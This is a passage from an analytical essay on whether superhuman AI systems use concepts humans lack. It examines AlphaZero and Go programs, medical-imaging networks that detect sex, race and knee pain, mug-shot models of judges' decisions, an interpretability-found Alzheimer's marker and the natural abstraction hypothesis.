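Most concepts were hard to read from the untrained network, but many became readable at around 32,000 training steps. The network learned the value of the pieces first and adopted standard opening moves soon afterward, between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best predicted its evaluations were close to those in beginners' books.

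Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between these versions before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 misjudged material, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the next two versions improved mainly in king safety. His opinion matches the order in which the probes found the concepts.

### How much human concepts leave unexplained

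From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe in the middle of AlphaZero's network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. This shows that AlphaZero's features contain most of the information in that score. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge human concepts cover, because the features may also contain information that the score lacks.

To measure what AlphaZero knows beyond human concepts, one would have to predict its evaluation from those concepts and see how much is left over. McGrath and colleagues did fit a formula of this kind:

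$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_6c_6 + b)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the predicted evaluation, the $c$'s are six Stockfish scores (material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats), and tanh keeps the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. They used the formula to track each score's weight during training. Material mattered almost from the start, while king safety, threats and mobility became important at about 32,000 steps. They gave no figure for how much of the evaluation the formula explained.

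Even that figure would not have measured new concepts. A weighted sum of six scores omits the interactions among them, as well as every other concept on the researchers' list. The part of the evaluation that the sum leaves unexplained could also reflect looking ahead. Among the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score, the researchers found 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network apparently counts a capture that is about to happen, while Stockfish's evaluation leaves such captures to its search. Both programs handle the capture correctly, so this difference involves no unfamiliar idea.

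Unfamiliar concepts are more likely to be in the later layers. After about the tenth layer, most human concepts became no easier to read from the network's activity, and some, such as threats, became harder. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either choose a move or compute features the researchers had not tested for. They also split each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without labels. One pattern in an early layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

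### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues developed a way to find concepts in AlphaZero without naming them first. They looked for directions in the network's feature space that could explain why AlphaZero chose one plan over another.

Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's features after $t$ moves of the sequence that AlphaZero's search prefers, and $z_t^{-}$ its features after $t$ moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for the list of numbers $v$ that solves

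$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present throughout the preferred sequence as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, and keeping it small tends to make most of them zero. A list of all zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so a usable version must also require some minimum difference.

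Suppose the features are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred sequence and (2, 1, 1) in the worse one. Only the second number differs, so the solution is zero except in its second entry. Real layers have thousands of features, and many directions would separate a single pair of sequences. The researchers therefore compared each preferred sequence with several worse ones that branched off at different moves. The problem is convex, so if no small change improves a solution, it is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

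They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. This favoured concepts that the program learned late. They also chose layers in which AlphaZero's own games varied in more independent directions than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, for example, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 directions and the human games in 7,857.

### Filtering the candidates

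Many of the resulting directions were familiar concepts or applied to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. The student learned faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. For some concepts, 50 passes through a small set of examples had the same effect as up to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

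The second filter was for novelty. Let $h_1, h_2, \dots$ be the main directions in which the network's features vary across human games, and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ the main directions for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score compares how well the first $k$ directions of each kind can reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\|^2$$

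A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried.

The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. In the teaching stage, the researchers also discarded concepts that earlier versions of AlphaZero already had, so the first figure doesn't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. But this stage favours concepts that a learner can pick up from a few examples, and so tends to remove the ones that would be hardest for people. The study therefore can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human learning.

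The novelty score is also limited because it compares positions that people reach with positions that AlphaZero reaches, and AlphaZero's network processes both sets. A concept that players understand could score as novel if they rarely reach positions where it matters.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried to solve four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

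| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If the changes were whole numbers of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3 given these results, so the improvement is less certain than the published figure suggests.

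The experiment also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the sets at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange answers, and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters routinely look for surprising ideas. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this possibility. The researchers made this comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

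One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero attacked a knight with the same bishop, waited for Black to drive it away with a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but Black's pawn advance weakens the protection around the king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and bishop, which are worth less, and keep developing the other pieces. White then stands better, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its original square.

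In another example, most players would keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage.

The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "something new". One described White's plan to push a pawn near its own king as useful but "not natural". Even after seeing the solutions, they found some of the ideas hard to spot.

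### New concepts or new priorities

These results could mean that the grandmasters learned new concepts, or that they learned to combine and rank familiar ones differently. The examples favour the second explanation, because players have long known about provoking a weakness, sacrificing material and switching the attack to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say that the elements of the concept behind the queen sacrifice are individually known, but that their combination was new. They also suggest that AlphaZero plays differently from people partly because it puts less emphasis on material and moves more readily between the two sides of the board.

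People can misjudge the value of a familiar concept for a long time. The Berlin defence is a well-known reply to one of the oldest chess openings. Players considered it slightly inferior for many years until Kramnik made it popular at the top level. McGrath and colleagues found that one training run of AlphaZero favoured it early on, while another came to favour the traditional alternative. People now consider the two replies about equally good. Both the change in human opinion and the difference between the runs concerned a move that players already knew.

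The best evidence for a new concept is that even the researchers couldn't say exactly what some of the puzzles had in common. They describe the queen-sacrifice concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive ends, but warn that this description may be incomplete. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. It may therefore be a concept that people can learn from examples but cannot yet state. But it may also be hard to describe because the direction in the network mixes several ideas, and a score of two out of four isn't enough to tell which is true.

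Schut and colleagues argue that any description in words will make a new concept sound familiar, because words carry existing ideas. This is a fair reason not to judge a concept's novelty by how its description sounds. One could instead give some grandmasters only a written description of the concept, such as "consider giving up material to keep a lasting weakness near the king", and others only examples of it. If the description helped as much as the examples, the concept would be a short combination of familiar ones. If only the examples helped, and only on puzzles from the same concept, that would be good evidence that the human vocabulary lacks the concept.

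The study also doesn't show how much these concepts contribute to AlphaZero's strength. Researchers could suppress the direction for each concept and measure how many Elo points the program loses. Until someone does this, it's unclear whether new concepts account for much of its lead over people or almost none of it.

### Recent attempts to put moves into words

Language models offer another way to test whether familiar ideas can explain an engine's choices. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) score an explanation by whether the pattern it describes also applies to new positions. When asked only to explain moves, leading language models did surprisingly badly and often just described features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the models look for properties that appear in the continuation after one move but not after another. This nearly tripled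 the average score, and the method also found useful patterns in Go, draughts and shogi (Japanese chess).

The explanations are in ordinary language, so the improvement shows that people had failed to explain moves partly because they hadn't found the right words. The engine may still use different patterns, since an explanation can predict which moves an engine will choose without describing how it chooses them.

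Other researchers examine the network itself. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes features by the squares on which they are most active, then checks each description with a programmed rule. The check measures how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the rule holds. Three chess players also rated how consistent and how complex the features seemed. Testing a description against a rule is stricter than naming a feature from a few examples, but researchers can write rules only for patterns they recognise, so any new concepts would be among the features that fit no rule.

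Some familiar ideas also turn up in surprisingly small parts of a network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a study in which Litman found a single component of the chess network Maia-3 that discourages "aimless" knight moves. Litman examined the component by switching off parts of the network, which gives better evidence that the network uses an idea than a successful probe does.

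### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo's famous move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver of DeepMind explains in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move.

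Silver calls AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line an idea from outside human knowledge of the game. But players already had the concept of a shoulder hit and just didn't realise that one could work on the fifth line. The move is therefore a better example of a mistaken rule than of a missing concept. AlphaGo may have used a distinction unfamiliar to players to determine that the rule didn't apply here, but we can't tell from the move alone.

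AlphaGo Zero also learned a mixture of familiar and new sequences. Silver says that during 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, and professionals have since adopted several of these. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, who concluded in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

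Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of each decision, which required simulating 58 billion game patterns. Human decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared, and players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before. The two changes were associated, but the researchers say only that AI "may have" caused the improvement.

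*Computers and chess masters* reports a similar effect that Choi and colleagues found. The quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until a strong open-source program came out in early 2017. The improvement exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly while their peers did. This comparison is the best evidence that AI caused the change, because both groups lived through the same period and could hear about the same famous games.

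It's less clear what the players learned. A professional could improve by memorising a program's opening moves, by correcting a few rules such as the one about shoulder hits, or by learning a new way to judge positions. Shin and colleagues' measure of novelty doesn't distinguish between these, because a move can be new to the record without involving a new idea. To separate memory from understanding, researchers could test whether players who trained with AI still choose better moves in positions that no program's published games cover. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program like AlphaGo Zero, but memorising moves would also produce that rise.

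Human players' moves had also gradually come to match the programs' moves more often over the previous 300 years, when there was no program to copy. This suggests that players could have learned part of what the programs taught them through ordinary study.

Go programs still have most of their lead over human players. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, well over a thousand points below AlphaGo Zero. Concepts that nobody has managed to learn could account for some of the remaining gap, but much of it comes from search, since AlphaGo Zero's network alone is rated below the best human players.

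### What amateurs can see and Go programs cannot

Superhuman programs can also lack concepts that people have. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Even amateurs can follow a group around the board and see whether it is in danger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that the strongest programs can badly misjudge the danger when the group forms a ring.

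Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program. The opponent led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a strong player in general. The same method worked against other top programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned it and beat the programs without computer help during the games.

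KataGo searched ahead in these games, but this did not make up for the wrong evaluation. The network rated the threatened stones as safe, so nothing directed the search toward the threat. Training the program against the attack helped, but the researchers could still find new versions that worked. A follow-up study in 2024 found the same weakness in a program built on a different type of network, so the flaw isn't limited to one design.

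Ring-shaped groups in serious danger are rare in normal play, which probably explains why self-play never corrected the mistake. A program can become far stronger than any human by learning the distinctions that usually decide its games, and still miss one that an amateur would easily apply. We therefore can't infer from a system's overall strength which human concepts it has.

Chess networks can have similar gaps. In Chess960, the pieces move as in ordinary chess, but the back row is shuffled at the start. Lomasov and colleagues report that Ruoss's searchless network falls closer to amateur level in Chess960. Human grandmasters can't rely on their opening knowledge there either, but they can still apply what they know about king safety and weak pawns. Some of the network's knowledge seems tied to the positions it trained on, even where the corresponding human concepts are more general.

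## Signals in images and records that experts had not used

The best evidence that machines use distinctions people lack comes from medical images and records. In several cases, networks have detected facts that specialists could not see at all, so more consistent use of what specialists already saw can't explain the result.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They don't learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's, and few had thought it possible. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues showed that a network trained on almost 1.8 million photographs could do it. Its area under the curve (AUC), the measure also used for the stroke models, was 0.97. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time.

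Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Their network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source, so some of what it had learned was specific to the original collection, but most of its ability carried over.

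Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out how a network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. They trained a network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes, leaving out diseased ones in case some diseases are more common in one sex. With so few photographs, it reached an AUC of only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. The researchers then mapped which parts of each photograph most affected the network's answer, and used the network to alter photographs so that it scored them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained structures that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, became sharper.

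These pictures suggested 14 differences between the sexes. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of the nine held up in another 400. Men's retinas have longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points. Vessels also cover more of the upper quarter on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc is darker. One difference nearly disappeared in the second round of testing. The share of the whole retina that vessels cover differed between men and women by 0.59 standard deviations in the 100 photographs, but by less than 0.01 in the 400. The five confirmed differences are small, at 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations.

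Delavari and colleagues next showed people pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked which was the man's. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and 31 people with no experience of such photographs were right 52.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation about the new features and 50 practice pairs with answers. After it, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

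AUC is the probability of choosing correctly between two photographs, one of each sex, so these scores are comparable with the networks'. After training, people scored close to Delavari's network and far below Poplin's. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage over novices, presumably because they had never needed to look for signs of sex. Their failure before training is therefore weak evidence about what human eyes can detect. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill that takes professionals years to acquire. Novices performed as well as the professionals once researchers had found a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to them.

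Measurements that eye doctors already use can predict sex better than these five features. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula that combines measurements such as blood vessel angles, optic disc shape and the colour of the area around the disc. It reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults, more than half of the way from guessing to Poplin's score, although the two groups of people were different. Delavari and colleagues warn that the researchers tried about 40 measurements on the same photographs without allowing for chance findings, so some of the differences may not be real.

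The remaining gap doesn't have to come from one powerful feature that nobody has noticed. Suppose that $k$ independent measurements each differ between men and women by $d$ standard deviations, and that each follows a bell curve. The best way of combining them gives

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(d\,\sqrt{k/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Five measurements with $d = 0.25$, a typical value for the confirmed differences, give an AUC of 0.65. About 113 of them would give 0.97. Poplin's network could in principle owe its score to a hundred or so weak signs, each of which an eye doctor would understand at once, but nobody has found that many.

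The formula also suggests that people may have learned something from the 50 practice pairs that the presentation didn't mention. The five features overlap heavily, since a retina with more branching points will have more branches, so together they should give somewhat less than 0.65, but people scored 66%. Testing a group that saw the pairs without the presentation would have shown how much people learned from the pairs alone.

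The sex signal in retinal images has persisted after reasonable checks for artefacts. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) again used networks to predict sex, this time in patients whose diabetes had damaged their retinas. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, and still obtained AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The networks responded mainly to the centre of the retina in women and to the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but the researchers don't know which features in those areas mattered.

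### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. They could also predict it from chest CT scans (0.87–0.96) and mammograms (0.81). The researchers say that radiologists generally think the task is almost impossible, but the main paper reports no test of radiologists, so the human baseline is much less certain than it is for retinas.

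Gichoya and colleagues checked many possible explanations:

| What the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 |
| X-ray without information about bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-ray, after training on patients with an equal mix of diseases | 0.75 |

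In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also performed well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the research team could no longer recognize as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues couldn't trace the signal to any feature or part of the body. The last row of the table suggests that disease may have helped the networks more than the other checks imply, but it is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't discuss it.

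Researchers have since found several ordinary sources for at least part of models' ability to identify race from X-rays, which had looked like a distinction beyond human perception. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), a model can identify race from only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, which discards all anatomy. The same paper identifies the position used for the X-ray as a major contributor. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links the ability to how hospitals take their images. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a method that describes in words how two sets of images differ. Its comparison of White and Asian patients also pointed more to the circumstances of the X-ray than to anatomy.

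A network can do well at a second hospital and still rely on differences in how the images were taken. If both hospitals tend to X-ray some groups of patients in bed and others standing up, a network that learns this difference at one will also succeed at the other. However, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still did well when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, so differences in equipment are unlikely to fully explain their performance.

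Some of the remaining signal may be anatomical. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel of experts looked for differences in X-rays that had been altered to change a network's prediction of race. The differences included the volume of the upper lungs and the height of the collarbones relative to the top of the lungs. The panel thought the collarbones might reveal bedside X-rays or a curved spine, but each of these would have changed the prediction in the opposite direction. People can describe collarbone height in a few words and measure it, but they don't know why it is related to race.

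A similar study of heart scans shows how easily a data set can create such a signal. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), networks could tell Black from White patients with very high accuracy from a single MRI image. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the image, and was low when they cropped the image tightly around the heart. The networks responded most to fat under the skin and to flaws in the image. The White patients in the sample happened to have been scanned earlier, and the researchers think small changes in the scanning procedure may have left different flaws. Fat under the skin is a real property of the patient, but the results don't support the idea that the networks had found a hidden difference between hearts.

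### Two targets for the same knee X-rays

Two studies of the same 36,369 knee X-rays show that what a network is trained to predict can determine whether an experiment is able to find a missing concept.

In Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the network had to work through findings that people had named. One part of it, $g$, looks at the X-ray $x$ and scores ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Another part, $f$, sees only those ten scores and predicts the severity of arthritis:

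$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

A radiologist can read the ten scores, correct one and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues also built a model that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They trained the two parts separately, one after the other, or both at once, and compared them with an ordinary network without that restriction. Knee errors are in grade points, and lower is better in both columns.

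| Model | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concepts, one part after the other | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concepts, both parts at once | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For knees, the restriction did not hurt performance and may have improved it. For birds, it raised the error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Training both parts at once gave the smallest increase, but it allows the network to adjust its concepts to improve the final answer, so its "wing colour" may carry information about more than the colour of the wing.

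The knee result seems to show that a network loses nothing by reasoning in human concepts. But the target was the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard scale of severity, and radiologists assign that grade by looking at findings like the ten in the model. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) confirms that practitioners can assess the grade from them. Let $c$ be the ten findings, $y$ the grade, and $n$ some other feature of the knee that radiologists don't consider. If radiologists work out the grade from $c$, then

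$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid c, n\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid c\,]$$

Knowing $n$ doesn't improve the prediction, so adding it would not change the concept ceiling, even if $n$ were the main cause of the patient's pain. A network that detected $n$ and adjusted its prediction would move further from the radiologists' answer. *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a newer explainable system, is also built to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, so high accuracy there wouldn't show whether concepts are missing either.

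In 2021 another team, which shared a member with Koh's, trained a network on these X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. On patients it had not seen, the network accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Both figures are low, but the network helped explain why Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, a long-standing puzzle that had led many researchers to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress. Black patients in the study reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did, on a scale whose standard deviation was about 16. Comparing patients with the same grade narrowed this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same network score narrowed it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

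The researchers tested several less interesting explanations. The network's score has finer steps than the grade, but it still predicted pain better when they grouped it into five levels. It also did better than the grade within each racial group, so it wasn't just predicting pain from race. They found no sign that it relied on flaws in the images or on the habits of one clinic. Networks trained on a diverse group of patients explained about 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, but a network trained on the same number of images, none from Black patients, explained only 2.3 times as much. Kellgren and Lawrence developed their scale decades ago with White British patients, and it may have left out signs that are more common in other groups.

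It is less clear that the network has a new concept. The grade and other findings that radiologists commonly record accounted for 73% of the variation in its score. The other 27% could include a sign nobody has described, but also exact measurements of familiar signs, interactions between them, and error. The researchers couldn't say which features the network used. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they had also trained it to predict 19 findings that radiologists score, which would have favored familiar concepts.

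Combining the two designs would be more informative. A researcher could train a bottleneck model to predict pain through the radiologists' findings, then compare it with an unrestricted network. If the unrestricted network did better, the X-rays would contain information about pain that the listed findings miss. Adding exact measurements to the list would then show how much of that information is new.

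### Judges and mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for unnoticed signals in judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. A model trained to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone accounted for up to half of their predictable variation. An earlier version, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, reports that the mug shot remained highly predictive after controlling for race, skin colour, other demographics and facial features that psychologists had already studied.

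To find out what the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of faces for which the model predicted different chances of jail, and asked people to describe how the faces differed. Two descriptions stood out, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". Both were related to judges' decisions even after controlling for the known features. In their 2023 working paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan say that people, including experts, did not already know of these features, even tacitly.

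That last claim needs care because the model was predicting human behaviour. If grooming affects judges, the model has found a distinction that they already use without knowing it, much like Polanyi's example of recognising a face. Alternatively, grooming may only accompany something else that judges see, such as signs of homelessness or drug use. An experiment that changed only a defendant's appearance could separate these possibilities. In either case, the finding is about judges, and it doesn't show that a well-groomed defendant is more likely to return to court.

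### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a marker for Alzheimer's disease that it had found by examining Pleiades, a biological model developed by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* explains how researchers worked out what the model relied on.

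The researchers first used probes, which showed that methylation and DNA fragment length were both easy to read from the model's features. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nine of these features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect Alzheimer's, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work on the disease had concentrated on methylation.

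Next they tried to predict disease without Pleiades. They computed seven simple measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in a group of 81 people. They used a weighted sum of these 11 to calculate the probability of disease. On 25 people from a separate study, this formula had an AUC of 0.78. The same procedure gave 0.55 for methylation alone and 0.54 for estimates of which cells the DNA came from. Combining all three kinds of data gave 0.84.

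With only 25 people in the test, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95. The interval for methylation runs from 0.29 to 0.79, so the test doesn't firmly establish that length is the better marker. The formula failed to detect Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it doesn't detect brain disease in general. But Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect another difference between the patients and the healthy volunteers, or how laboratories handled the blood. Work on larger groups was under way when the results appeared.

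DNA fragment length is a familiar concept, and biologists know why certain lengths are common. A stretch of 147 base pairs (the units of DNA) wraps around a protein core, and a stretch of 167 also includes the piece that links one core to the next. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours. The new idea was to try using them to detect Alzheimer's. Goodfire itself describes interpretability as a way to decide which of many possible signals to test first.

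### New concepts or neglected ones

These cases fall into different grades of novelty, from concepts with a short definition to ones that people may never learn:

| Signal | What people can do with it now | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length in Alzheimer's | Define it briefly and measure it | Very small test; possible confounders |
| Grooming and heavy faces | Name it in a word or two | May stand for something else judges see |
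| Sex from retinas | Define five signs and learn to use them, up to 66% | Most of the best network's lead is unexplained |
| Race from X-rays | Define several signs, many of them about how staff took the image | Nobody has tested what people can learn |
| Knee pain | Predict most of the network's score from familiar findings | The rest may be exact measurement or error |

None of these signals has proved impossible for people to learn. Whenever researchers have identified part of a signal, it has been a familiar property that nobody had thought relevant. This may partly reflect their methods, since people can only name what they have words for. The parts of the retina and knee signals that remain unexplained are therefore the best candidates for new concepts, though many weak, familiar signs could also account for them.

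The network had learned a new fact about a concept eye doctors already had, the branching blood vessel. Such a finding doesn't fit neatly into either view. The network didn't need a new concept, but it also wasn't applying the doctors' method more quickly or steadily, because they had no method. The finding is closer to the better-use view because the existing human vocabulary is enough to state it.

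For anyone who wants AI systems to reason in understandable terms, it matters a great deal who chooses the terms. A system allowed to use any concept people understand could use vessel branches and fragment lengths, but one limited to the findings specialists currently consider important could not. In the Alzheimer's study, a list based on the earlier literature would have included methylation and cell types but not fragment length, and neither methylation nor cell types alone did much better than guessing.

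## Natural abstraction: why different minds might share concepts

When researchers have worked out what a medical network was detecting, it has usually been something people already had a word for, such as a blood vessel or the length of a DNA fragment. Perhaps there are a limited number of good ways to summarise the world, so people and machines that have to predict it tend to arrive at the same ones. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a detailed version of this idea. The hypothesis could be largely true without implying that superhuman performance comes from better use of familiar concepts, though it seems to favour that view, since a machine that shares our concepts can presumably beat us only by using them better.

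### Information that matters far away

A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Predicting the air's pressure on its container requires only its temperature, its volume and the number of molecules, because collisions scramble nearly all other information in a tiny fraction of a second. Knowing the exact velocities of a million molecules would not improve the prediction. Even a far more intelligent physicist would not find a second kind of temperature that improved it, or anything else that did, short of tracking practically every molecule.

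Wentworth treats this as a model for concepts in general. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides of a talk he gave, describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". If $X$ is the chunk and $Y$ is anything far from it, a good summary $f(X)$ satisfies

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Someone who knows the summary then gains nothing by learning the rest of $X$. "Far away" can mean much later as well as distant in space. The slides apply the idea to billiards, electronics and a pencil. For one system, they also list how strongly its parts vary together along successive independent directions: 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001. The first value is so much larger than the others that a single number can capture almost everything the parts have in common.

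The hypothesis adds two claims, which *Natural Abstraction* quotes from Wentworth's original statement: the summaries are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by humans", and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. The main reason to expect this is that no brain or network can store a full description of an object, and few tasks need one. An apple described atom by atom has about $10^{25}$ independent quantities, according to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), but its position and momentum are often enough.

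The claim about human concepts is more doubtful in some fields than in others. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the speed of a sled as an example of something a few facts can predict. A commenter objected that the social sciences are a notable exception. The objection seems fair, because one person's decision can change events decades later in ways no short summary of the society would have captured.

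### Natural latents

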